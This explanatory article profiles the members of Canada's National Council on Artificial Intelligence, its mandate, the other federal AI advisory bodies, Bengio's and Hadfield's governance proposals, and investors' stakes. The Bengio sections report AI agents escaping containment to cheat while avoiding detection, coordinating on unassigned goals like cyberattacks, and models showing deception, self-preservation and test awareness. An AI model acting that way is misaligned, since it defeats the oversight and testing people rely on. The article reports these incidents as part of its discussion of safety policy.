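# Who sits on Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence, and what the mix of members says about policy

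## What the council is and whom it advises

The Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence has 13 members who advise the Government of Canada on artificial intelligence (AI). Prime Minister Mark Carney launched it on 2 October 2026, four months after his government released AI for All, Canada's national AI strategy. The council only advises; ministers and their departments make the decisions and answer for them. Its members include AI researchers, investors, company leaders and public officials, and several run or invest in organisations that could gain or lose money from federal AI policy.

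### The 13 members

The government named the members in a news release, *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), but did not include biographies. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026) identified each member by position the same day. Three days later, a Canadian Press story published by BNN Bloomberg, *Carney will play active role in AI advisory council* (2026), added some details.

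| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Ajay Agrawal | Co-founder of Creative Destruction Lab, a program for start-ups, and of the investment firm Intrepid Growth Partners |
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and winner of the 2018 Turing Award |
| Sanja Fidler | Associate professor of computer science at the University of Toronto and former leader of a lab at the chipmaker Nvidia |
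| John Graham | President and chief executive of CPP Investments, which invests the money of the Canada Pension Plan |
| Gillian Hadfield | Professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on law and AI governance |
| Jordan Jacobs | Co-founder of Radical Ventures, a firm that invests in young AI companies |
| Eric Lamarre | Special adviser at the consulting firm McKinsey |
| Valérie Pisano | President and chief executive of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal |
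| Thomas Pitfield | Senator and former principal secretary to Carney |
| Jody Thomas | Former national security adviser |
| Louis Vachon | Former head of National Bank of Canada |
| Michelle Zatlyn | Co-founder of Cloudflare, an internet security and network company |
| Patrick Pichette (ex officio) | Chief executive of the federal government's new Digital Transformation Agency |

Pichette is the only ex officio member, meaning he sits on the council because of a post he holds. The government did not specify the post, but it is almost certainly his new one at the Digital Transformation Agency, so a successor there would presumably take over the seat. The other 12 appear to sit as individuals. They include Graham and Pisano, who both run large institutions but apparently would not lose their seats by changing jobs.

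The government also promised "international experts". The French version of the release, Premier ministre du Canada's *Le premier ministre Carney lance le nouveau Conseil national sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), refers more specifically to experts from abroad. Hadfield, who works at an American university, comes closest to that description, and Zatlyn, whose company is headquartered in San Francisco, may also count. If Carney had anyone else in mind, he did not name them at the launch.

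### The mandate

The council's core mandate includes advising on the "evolution" of AI for All. The government gave three examples of what it wants advice on: faster adoption of AI, support for national champions (domestic companies that a government helps to compete internationally) and sovereign AI infrastructure (data centres, chips and cloud services that a country controls under its own law). The core mandate also covers safer AI, the protection of Canadian democracy and the aim that all Canadians should prosper from AI. AI safety here means work to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend.

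The same release later gives a longer list of topics: competitiveness, adoption, the transformation of government, talent, research and infrastructure. Safety is not on it, although the government promised that the council would include leading experts on AI safety, governance and oversight.

The council's mandate refers to the "evolution" of AI for All, a strategy that already exists. Its three objectives are to build trust in AI, expand opportunity for Canadians and strengthen the country's sovereign control over critical AI capabilities. The full text is *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. In it, the government committed to changing how it carries out the strategy as technology and world politics change. The council's job is to advise on those changes, and its mandate does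 not include developing a new strategy.

Each objective has two "pillars". Trust covers protection from the harms of AI and partnerships with allied countries. Opportunity covers training, and the spread of AI through companies and public services. Sovereignty covers help for Canadian AI companies and the domestic supply of computing power, data and talent. Protection is the first pillar of AI for All, but it comes after adoption, champions and infrastructure in the council's mandate. Partnerships with allies, the sixth pillar, are not in the mandate.

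Although the council is devoted to adoption, Carney's statement in the release puts managing the risks ahead of seizing the opportunities, and the government's closing summary of the strategy begins with trust. In the strategy, the government also argues that protection makes wide adoption possible, because people will not use systems they consider dangerous. It writes that trust "is not a brake on innovation". That argument gives a safety researcher a clear place on the council, but it offers much less guidance for cases in which safety would require a company or a department to go slower.

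### The prime minister's part

Formally, the council advises the government, but Prime Minister Carney will also "play an active role" in setting its agenda, according to a statement from his office carried by BNN Bloomberg on 5 October. The statement said he would pay particular attention to areas where departments' mandates overlap, and called this an "all of government" approach. AI policy has many such overlaps. For example, a large data centre under Canadian control involves industrial policy, electricity supply and national security, and no single minister is responsible for all three.

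A small team in the Privy Council Office will support the council. This office is the public service department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. *Innovation department's top AI official elevated to new role in Privy Council* (Hemmadi, 2024) described it as the public service counterpart to the Prime Minister's Office, where the prime minister's political staff work. In July 2024, Mark Schaan moved from ISED to a senior position in the Privy Council Office, deputy secretary to the cabinet for artificial intelligence. The government did not say at the launch whether that position is connected to the council, or who works on the support team.

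The government describes the council's advice as "independent", according to Nichols. Members may well speak freely, but the prime minister, who receives the advice, will have considerable influence over which questions they consider, and the department that serves him will staff the meetings. Advice is more likely to lead to a decision when he raised the question himself, but a subject he would prefer to avoid may never reach the agenda, whatever the members think of it.

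None of this gives the council any legal authority. Ministers remain responsible for the result whether or not they follow its advice.

### The other federal AI bodies

The council is at least the fourth AI advisory council under the Liberal government, according to The Canadian Press. It is at least the sixth such body since 2019 if we count a temporary task force and a specialist group on safety.

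| Body | Start | Whom it advises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Council on AI | 2019 | The industry minister and the government | AI research, adoption, governance and social effects |
| Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group | February 2025 | The industry minister and the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Risks from AI systems |
| AI Strategy Task Force (finished) | September 2025 | The government | Recommendations for the strategy that became AI for All |
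| AI and Culture Advisory Council | Announced March 2026 | The government, through the culture and AI ministers, and the creative sector | Protection and growth of the cultural industries |
| AI and Labour Advisory Council | First meeting October 2026 | The government, through the AI ministry | Effects of AI on workers |
| The council | October 2026 | The prime minister and the government | The evolution of AI for All |

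The Advisory Council on AI's formal mandate already covers most of what Carney has asked the new council to do. Under ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*, its members advise on barriers to adoption, investment in computing infrastructure, safety research, governance, the use of AI in the public sector, and wider questions such as democracy, labour markets and national security. National champions are the only item in the new council's mandate that the older one doesn't clearly cover.

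A spokesperson for Carney distinguished the two bodies by type of advice, describing the older one as more focused on technical advice to the minister, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Le premier ministre jouera un «rôle actif» au sein du nouveau conseil* (2026). The public record fits that description poorly, because the older body, the Advisory Council on AI, discussed policy questions. ISED's *Meeting summaries* for 2023 show members discussing the government's AI bill at the time, a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI and Canada's position in the G7, the group of large advanced economies. In November 2023, they discussed the need for computing power under Canadian control and for more money for safety research. Two of these topics are back in the 2026 mandate.

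In its overview of the federal AI advisory bodies, ISED promised that the council's work would "build on, rather than replace" that of the Advisory Council on AI and the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group. The main change, then, is who receives the advice. The Advisory Council on AI answers to the minister of one department, who also appoints its members, while the new council advises the head of government, who can settle a dispute between departments. ISED did not explain what happens if the bodies give conflicting advice.

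The two safety mandates overlap most directly. The Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group works with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that opened in November 2024, and helps it choose research priorities. ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* lists ten members, most of them university researchers, with Bengio as chair. His seat on the new council gives the group an informal link to the prime minister that it did not have before.

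The AI Strategy Task Force, by contrast, was temporary. Its 28 members, including Agrawal and Pichette, came from industry, universities and civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as charities, unions and rights groups). According to ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*, each member was to consult their network on an assigned theme, such as research and talent, and bring back recommendations. The task force ended its work after AI for All launched in June 2026.

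Labour and culture also have advisory councils tied to ministers. In BetaKit's *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says*, AI minister Evan Solomon's office called the labour council a "standing consultation mechanism between labour and the AI ministry". It first met on 5 October 2026, the Monday after Carney's announcement. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) reported that representatives of 12 unions sit on it with Solomon, a senator and the secretary of state for labour. According to CUPE, the union representatives used the first meeting to ask for limits on workplace surveillance and a ban on automated decisions to dismiss workers.

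The AI and Culture Advisory Council is a joint project of Solomon and the culture minister, Marc Miller. The federal government promised the council at a summit in Banff, to advise on both protecting cultural industries and helping them grow (Government of Canada, *Leaders, creators and innovators come together at Canada’s first-ever national summit*, 2026). Neither body appears in ISED's overview, which lists only the National Council on Artificial Intelligence, the two bodies attached to the industry department and the finished task force as advisers on AI.

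### What the government has not published

The rules of the Advisory Council on AI are public. The industry minister appoints members for two years, with the possibility of two more, and picks co-chairs from among them. Members who serve as individuals are unpaid, act in a personal capacity, and must withdraw from a discussion if they have a conflict of interest. The council meets by videoconference four to six times a year, and ISED writes summaries that it may publish. The Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group has nearly identical rules, except that it has a single chair and meets every six to eight weeks.

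For the council, the government has published nothing comparable. The October release and ISED's overview, as it stood in November 2026, contain:

- no terms of reference
- no name of a chair
- no length of term
- no word on pay
- no meeting dates
- no undertaking to publish the advice

It is also unclear whether the members will agree on joint recommendations or give Carney 13 separate opinions. Joint recommendations would require Bengio and the investors to settle their disagreements before the prime minister saw them. The Privy Council Office may have internal rules on this. No report of a first meeting, a new member or a departure seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

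Judging by the older Advisory Council on AI, published rules would be of limited help. ISED posted summaries of five meetings of the Advisory Council in 2023. The next summary is from June 2025, after a gap of 19 months, and ISED had added no more by August 2026. Either the members met far less often than their terms of reference require, or ISED stopped posting the summaries; the page doesn't show which. The summaries attribute views to "members" and almost never identify which member held them. ISED must also approve any report by the Advisory Council before it is published.

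Even an equally full record of the new council would therefore not show who argued for what. For now, the best guide to what Carney will hear is what each member has argued in public and what each has at stake.

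## The safety and governance researchers: Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield

Two of the council's 13 members work mainly on the safety or governance of AI. Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI systems and now warns that people could lose control of them. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist who studies AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that regulate how companies build and use AI. Both want binding rules for AI companies. Their proposals differ most on what role private businesses should have in enforcing those rules.

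### Bengio's path from deep learning to safety

Bengio spent most of his career on deep learning, in which a program learns from examples by adjusting the connections in a large artificial neural network. He founded Mila, the Montreal research institute, and won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) calls the award the most prestigious in computer science. In 2014 he, Dzmitry Bahdanau and Kyunghyun Cho built a translation system that learned which words of the original sentence to focus on as it produced each word of the translation. ChatGPT and its competitors depend on this technique, which researchers call attention.

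Bengio described his change of mind in an essay for the news site Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He wrote that for a long time he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that somebody else would find a fix in time. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 convinced him that AI was much further along than he had assumed, and that researchers still did not know how to control the systems they were working towards. He then decided to devote his life to reducing the risks.

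His fellow prize winners disagree about how dangerous deep learning is, so expertise in the field clearly does not settle the question. Hinton also became a prominent critic of the AI race, but LeCun has long considered such fears premature. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio mentions many debates with LeCun, whom he calls a friend, and complains of powerful lobbies against regulation.

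By 2026 Bengio could support his warnings with incidents as well as forecasts. On 11 September, his *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discussed recent misbehaviour by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Some had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection. Others had coordinated on goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. Five days later he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026).

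### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research on what advanced AI can do, what harm it could cause and how to limit that harm. The project grew out of the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. About 30 countries, along with the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, nominated experts to advise on it.

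The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Before the second launch, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’* (2026) that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year. Since the first edition, some of the most advanced models had shown early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness. A model with situational awareness can recognise, for example, that it is being tested, so its good behaviour in a test is less reassuring. Bengio's team also found that capabilities were improving faster than the methods for keeping models safe.

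The report does not recommend particular policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can all support it. This limits what Bengio can write as its chair, but on the council he can tell Carney how he would respond to the evidence. His own proposals go much further than the report.

### How LawZero's system would work

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that grew out of Mila. He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he wanted to put safety ahead of commercial interests, in response to evidence that leading AI models were becoming more deceptive and more inclined to preserve themselves. He is its scientific director and, according to Hemmadi (2025) in *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio’s non-profit lab*, shares the presidency with Sam Ramadori, a former technology company chief who runs the organisation as executive director.

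Companies usually train an AI agent in two stages. The model first learns to imitate human writing, then receives rewards for giving answers that people like or for completing tasks. Bengio argues that both stages can give it unintended goals. Human writing contains plenty of deceit and self-preservation for the model to imitate, and the model may learn to cheat to get rewards.

LawZero is trying to build a different kind of system, which it calls Scientist AI. It would estimate what is true and would have no goals of its own. When LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation, it described the aim as moving beyond imitating people to understanding and explaining data. Bengio and colleagues had set out the design earlier that year in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It works roughly like this:

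1. The system studies data, including things that people have written. It treats a written statement as evidence that someone made the claim, which leaves open whether the claim is true.
2. It generates several theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability.
3. To answer a question, it works out the answer under each theory, then averages the answers, giving more weight to the more probable theories.
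4. When another AI system proposes an action, the question becomes how likely that action is to cause harm. If the probability is above a limit that people have set, a guardrail blocks the action.

The calculation in the last two steps is:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose an AI agent wants to install a program on a hospital's network. Based on the evidence, there is a 90% probability that the program is a routine update, which would have a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and a 10% probability that it contains malicious code, which would have a 40% chance. The overall probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.1% plus 0.1 × 40%, or about 4.1%. If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the installation. A system that considered only the most probable theory would have estimated 0.1% and allowed it.

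The probabilities attached to the theories could be wrong too. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues proposed a more cautious test, which judges an action by the most alarming theory that is still plausible. In the hospital example, the estimate would rise to 40%. But a guardrail this cautious would also stop many harmless actions.

The absence of goals matters because an AI system with goals could give false estimates to achieve them. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, describes a system that reasons from evidence and could eventually serve as a guardrail for other advanced models. It would also have no memory, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. This would make it much harder for the system to pursue a plan from one question to the next.

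People must still decide what counts as harm, and the guardrail must predict the effects of the agent's actions, which could take a lot of computing power. A system without goals can also become part of one that has them, if somebody keeps asking it which action would best achieve an aim and then carries out the answers. Bengio has since extended the design and believes that an honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that those guarantees would hold up in practice. They also argue that leading companies are advancing so fast, and spending so much, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

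### The money from Canada and Germany

LawZero began with about US$30 million in donations, SiliconANGLE reported. The donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation associated with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The sum was modest by the standards of AI research, and LawZero soon sought funding from governments.

In February 2026, AI minister Evan Solomon announced that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, The Logic reported. LawZero could not yet say how much it was seeking. The same month, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that identified LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

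The amount came on 16 September at the ALL IN conference in Montreal, where LawZero (2026) announced joint funding of up to C$300 million from the two governments. That figure is a maximum, although Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported the full amount as secured. Neither Soltys nor Fortin gives Canada's share. In his October essay, Bengio put the commitment at more than $200 million without naming a currency. This is probably the same sum in US dollars.

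LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, which it will set up with the Canadian data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Ramadori expected to be able to expand the staff from roughly 40 to 100 within a year, and eventually to well over 300, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

Solomon presented the funding as an investment in both Canadian sovereignty and safety. Bengio also discusses the two together, for example in RBC's interview *AI's Power, Pitfalls and Potential*, which covers Canada's dependence on cloud services. This overlap helps explain why a government that wants faster AI adoption would spend so much on one of the AI industry's best-known critics. LawZero is a safety project that also brings scientists and computing capacity to Canada. The grant is therefore weak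 evidence that Ottawa accepts Bengio's view of how fast AI should advance.

It also complicates LawZero's independence. Soltys reported that the organisation has said its non-profit structure insulates it from market and government pressures. If the full sum arrives, two governments will have given it roughly seven times as much as its first donors did. Bengio wrote in October that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more, so he has a direct stake in the future spending of the government he advises.

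### Bengio's proposals in October 2026

Bengio published his essay in Transformer on 8 October, six days after Carney named him to the council. He addressed it to researchers at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, and asked those who put safety first to leave.

Bengio mainly argues that safety work inside these companies does not slow the race enough, because it can conflict with their aim of releasing the next model. He also rejects their justification for racing. He writes that each company believes it must be the first to reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, because its rivals would use that power less responsibly. In his view, no company is prepared to build such AI safely, and neither are the two leading countries, the United States and China.

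Bengio accepts that there are good reasons to stay, since employees have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to bring about change. He deals less directly with another reason, which is that less careful people may take over the work if the most careful resign. Departures would slow a company only if it struggled to replace those who left, or if their resignations changed the minds of politicians and the public. Bengio also has a stake in what these researchers decide, since they could go to LawZero, which wants to more than double its staff.

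In the essay, Bengio takes an unusual view for a government adviser. He does not believe the world is on track to get sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies themselves are asking for it. He has still kept pressing for regulation. The week before, he had briefed the United Nations Security Council on recent AI incidents, and he wrote afterwards that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable.

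Bengio also joined Hinton and more than 400 other scientists in calling for an international AI regulator. In an open letter, they asked for AI breaches to be made public, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026). *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) reported that the scientists also wanted models capable of hacking to be cut off from the internet by default.

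Ottawa could act on parts of this alone. Parliament could, for instance, require companies operating in Canada to report serious AI incidents, and could restrict how they connect dangerous models to the internet. Canada has much less influence over the pace of research in California or Beijing, so on that subject Bengio could realistically ask Carney only to argue for a slowdown and an international regulator when he meets other leaders.

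Bengio has other ways to reach the government. He already advises the industry minister as chair of the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group. He also sits on the advisory board of a research fund supported by Canada and the United Kingdom, which offers researchers computing time and grants of up to $1.8 million for work on keeping advanced AI under human oversight (Government of Canada, 2025). He frequently counsels policymakers around the world (Hemmadi, 2026).

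Neither Bengio nor Hadfield appears to have said publicly, in any detail, what they hope to achieve on the council. Their earlier work is a better guide to their aims, and Hadfield's began well before ChatGPT.

### Hadfield's career and her view of the problem

Hadfield trained in both law and economics at Stanford University. She was the first director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society at the University of Toronto, and now holds a chair in AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. According to *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation* (Dino, 2026), she is also on the faculty of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, and works part-time at Google as a visiting researcher. She was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023.

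Hadfield therefore has inside knowledge of the frontier companies. She still works part-time as a researcher at one of them, Google, while Bengio, her fellow council member, urges safety-minded researchers to leave such companies. Her post is a smaller commitment than the jobs Bengio had in mind. But it gives her a stake in the subject, because Google would have to follow, and pay for, the kind of regulation she proposes.

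Hadfield approaches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, through contract theory. She and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell compared alignment to contracting in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). No contract can cover every situation. If a company hires someone to move boxes across a room as fast as possible, and a vase stands in the way, the worker will walk around it even though the contract does not mention vases. The worker fills the gap with ordinary social rules and knows that breaking them has consequences. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

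Designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would soon find another object they had forgotten. The two researchers concluded that AI systems need some ability to recognise and follow the norms of the society around them. Hadfield's emphasis therefore differs from Bengio's. She expects safe AI to depend on institutions, just as human behaviour depends on courts, customs and regulators as well as good character.

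### How regulatory markets work

Hadfield's best-known proposal for such an institution is the regulatory market. She developed it with Jack Clark, who was then policy director at OpenAI and later co-founded its competitor Anthropic. They first described it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and returned to it in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023).

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and struggle to update them quickly. Companies have the knowledge, but if they regulate themselves, they do not answer to voters. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would decide what level of risk is acceptable and license private regulators that can show their methods keep risk within that level. Every company in the market would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but could choose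 which one. The private regulators would write the detailed requirements and check that their clients meet them, while the government would check the regulators.

Consider a simple case with invented numbers. Ottawa decides that AI agents that make payments for bank customers may make no more than ten unauthorised payments per million. It licenses two regulators, which a typical bank could compare as follows:

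| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Bank staff approve every payment over $500 | Software checks every payment and blocks suspicious ones |
| Annual fee | $400,000 | $900,000 |
| Bank's other annual costs | $1.6 million | $100,000 |
| Total annual cost | $2 million | $1 million |
| Unauthorised payments per million | 6 | 8 |

Both regulators meet the target, so the bank can choose B and save $1 million a year. Regulator A now has a reason to develop a cheaper method. Ottawa did not need to know in advance whether staff or software would work better, and if someone invents a third method, banks can use it without waiting for Parliament to amend a law. The main attraction of the idea is that private regulators would compete to find better ways of meeting a public standard.

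### Would private regulators be too lenient?

The obvious objection is that a regulator may go easy on its clients, since they pay its fees and can take their business elsewhere. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate investments the banks were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and reply that the government must regulate the regulators. It would measure their results against the target and could suspend or cancel the licence of any that fell short. A lenient regulator would then risk its whole business to win a few extra clients. The rating agencies did not face that threat, because the United States government officially recognised them but did not hold them to a target for accuracy.

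The example shows how strong the threat of losing a licence must be. Suppose Regulator B has 20 banks as clients and earns $18 million a year. It loosens its checks, which had annoyed customers by blocking legitimate payments, and five more banks sign up. Its income rises to $22.5 million, but unauthorised payments rise to 14 per million. If Ottawa would cancel B's licence on catching it, and B would lose that year's income, B gains from leniency only when the chance of getting caught is below 20%. B would be more careful still if it also counted the income it would lose in later years.

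Ottawa must be able to catch it, though, and this takes a lot of data. In a sample of one million payments where 10 unauthorised ones are expected, 14 could easily occur by chance. In a sample of ten million, the same rates would give 100 and 140, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. So the government still needs technical staff and access to company records, even though it has left the detailed rules to private regulators. It must also be willing to cancel a regulator's licence when most of the industry relies on that regulator.

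Rare disasters are a harder problem. A government can count unauthorised payments, but it cannot wait for an AI catastrophe before cancelling the responsible regulator's licence. It would have to set other targets, such as performance in safety tests or the number of near misses. These are less reliable, especially if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for everyday harms than for the loss of control that worries Bengio most.

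### What each would want from Ottawa

Bengio and Hadfield have already agreed on a long list of policies. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which they and others published in Science in 2024, calls on governments to require registration of powerful AI systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It also calls on governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally dangerous systems, and to halt it if necessary. In 2023, Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large AI models, arguing that governments cannot regulate systems they know nothing about.

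A registry and mandatory incident reports would be natural first joint requests from Bengio and Hadfield. Neither would require Carney to decide how fast AI should advance, and officials would need the information under almost any later law.

Beyond that, their priorities differ. Bengio distrusts commercial incentives and built LawZero as a non-profit to avoid them. He wants public money for a safer kind of AI, and slower AI development until it is ready. Hadfield wants to use commercial incentives by creating a market in which firms can make money from effective oversight. Her proposal would let companies keep selling AI as long as they met the government's targets. AI for All argues that trust encourages adoption, which fits easily with her proposal but not with Bengio's call for a slowdown.

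They would also disagree about what a target can achieve, at least for the most serious dangers. In a regulatory market, the government first decides how much risk to accept. Bengio's position is that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable, and no regulator can prove that a risk is zero. Hadfield could reply that a government still has to choose which systems to allow, and that it is better to state the limit than to leave it implicit. LawZero's guardrail needs a limit too, because someone must decide how likely harm has to be before the guardrail blocks an action.

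Their ideas could work together. If Scientist AI succeeds, a private regulator could use it to check its clients' AI agents, and the government could set the permitted level of risk. Ottawa would still need a law requiring companies to accept the checks, and the council can only recommend one.

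## The investors: Jordan Jacobs, Ajay Agrawal, John Graham and Louis Vachon

Four members of the council are current or former professional investors. Jordan Jacobs and Ajay Agrawal each co-founded an investment firm, John Graham runs CPP Investments, and Louis Vachon led National Bank of Canada. The rules Bengio and Hadfield want would raise costs for companies that some of these investors own shares in, while federal grants and contracts could make the same companies more valuable.

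Some of the four are also linked through business. CPP Investments, where Graham is chief executive, has put money into Jacobs's firm since 2019, and Graham's predecessor there is now one of Agrawal's business partners.

### Jacobs and Radical Ventures

Jacobs and Tomi Poutanen founded Radical Ventures in 2017, according to *Radical Ventures raises almost US$800M for growth fund* (Hemmadi, 2024). At the time, they were running Layer 6, a Toronto AI company they later sold to TD Bank. Radical is a venture capital firm, meaning it invests in young private companies in return for a share of ownership.

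Radical was an early investor in Cohere and Waabi, two of Canada's best-known AI companies. Cohere sells large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to businesses, and Waabi is developing self-driving trucks. CPP Investments' *Seeding the Future* puts Cohere's value at US$5.5 billion in 2025. It also lists foreign companies in Radical's portfolio, such as World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional spaces.

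On 15 September 2026, at Carney's investment summit in Toronto, Radical announced a fund for companies that are already growing fast. Scott (2026) reported in *Radical Ventures launches Canada’s largest AI fund with $1-billion USD first close* that the fund had raised "well over" US$1 billion from its first group of investors. Radical did not disclose the fund's target, but Hemmadi put it at US$4 billion two weeks later, when Carney named the council. Radical Ventures (2026) called the fund Canada's largest venture capital fund ever.

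The firm plans to concentrate this money in about 12 companies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* (2026). If the total reaches US$4 billion, each company would receive more than US$300 million on average, roughly the size of Radical's first fund for outside investors.

Jacobs argues that Canada produces plenty of excellent AI companies but has lacked "capital at the scale required to keep them here". He says that for decades the best ones went to American investors in their most important years, and so did much of the value they created. He told BNN Bloomberg that Ottawa could also help by becoming an earlier and more confident customer of Canadian technology.

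The shortage he describes is real enough that Ottawa is setting up its own growth fund. The new Radical fund will only partly relieve it, because the firm owes its investors the best return it can find, and that will often be abroad. Radical also invests in Silicon Valley, London and New York. *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (HedgeCo Insights, 2026) reports that Dean, Google's former chief scientist, announced on 2 December 2026 that Radical had co-led a US$1.2 billion investment in his new company, Discovery Loop.

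The Discovery Loop investment also puts Jacobs's firm at odds with Bengio. Dean said his company had run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents work to improve its models and systems. Bengio believes no company is ready to do such work safely. If Carney asked the council whether governments should slow this kind of research, Jacobs would be advising on a business his firm had just helped finance.

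### How a venture fund shares its gains

Venture firms mostly invest other people's money. Pension funds, banks and other institutions put money into a fund as limited partners, which means they don't manage it. The venture firm chooses the companies and typically keeps about 20% of the profit. It usually also charges an annual fee, often around 2% of the money in the fund, so it benefits from raising larger funds even before any investment pays off.

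Radical's own terms do not appear to be public. The figures below are invented and ignore the annual fee.

A fund pays $10 million for 20% of a start-up, and the founders and staff own the other 80%. A few years later, a larger company buys the start-up for $250 million. The fund receives $50 million, a profit of $40 million. The venture firm keeps a fifth of that profit, or $8 million, and the limited partners get $42 million. A pension fund that supplied half the money receives $21 million for its $5 million.

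If the start-up also gets a $10 million federal grant and uses it to finish a product sooner, the buyer pays $275 million. If Ottawa instead spent the $10 million on new shares amounting to 10% of the start-up, every existing owner's share would shrink by a tenth.

| Who receives what (millions) | No public money | $10 million grant | $10 million for a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff | $200 | $220 | $198 |
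| Limited partners | $42 | $46 | $41.6 |
| Venture firm | $8 | $9 | $7.9 |
| Government | $0 | $0 | $27.5 |
| Sale price | $250 | $275 | $275 |

The grant goes to the start-up, but it makes all the private owners richer. The limited partners gain $4 million and the venture firm gains $1 million, although neither applied for it. Taxpayers get no direct return and benefit only through any extra jobs and tax revenue.

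If Ottawa buys shares, it makes $17.5 million, and the private owners end up slightly worse off than with no public money. They would be better off only if the government's investment raised the sale price above about $278 million. A part-owner of a start-up therefore has a reason to recommend grants and contracts over share purchases, unless the company badly needs money and cannot find a private buyer for its shares.

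The example leaves out failure, which is common. If the start-up collapsed, the limited partners would lose almost all of the $10 million, because a venture firm's partners normally supply only a small part of a fund. Venture firms depend on a few very large successes to make up for these losses. This makes them willing to take risks that a government spending public money may not want to take.

### The federal decisions that matter to Radical

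Ottawa has already subsidised Cohere, one of the companies Radical has invested in. In December 2024, it committed up to C$240 million so that Cohere could buy computing power from a new data centre in Canada, which was to be run by CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips. If Cohere would otherwise have raised the same sum by selling shares to private investors, the public money kept the stakes of Radical and the other owners from shrinking.

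The AI for All strategy includes a C$500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which will sometimes take shares in promising AI companies, according to Scott (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder*. The government's C$25 billion Canada Strong Fund may do the same. In the past, Ottawa mostly gave start-ups grants and loans, or put money into venture capital firms and let them choose which companies to back.

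Some of the sharpest criticism came from the technology industry. Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a think tank close to the industry, told Scott that the plan made the government the venture capitalist "instead of unleashing private capital". Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business group, feared that officials would choose arbitrarily between companies. These critics also want help for business, but they would prefer it to reach many companies through general conditions such as taxes.

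Jacobs could gain or lose from the new fund, depending on its terms. Radical's fund, at US$4 billion (about C$5.6 billion), would be 11 times as large, so Ottawa is unlikely to outbid Radical and more likely to invest alongside firms like it. If Ottawa paid a generous price for its shares, the apparent value of the other investors' shares would rise.

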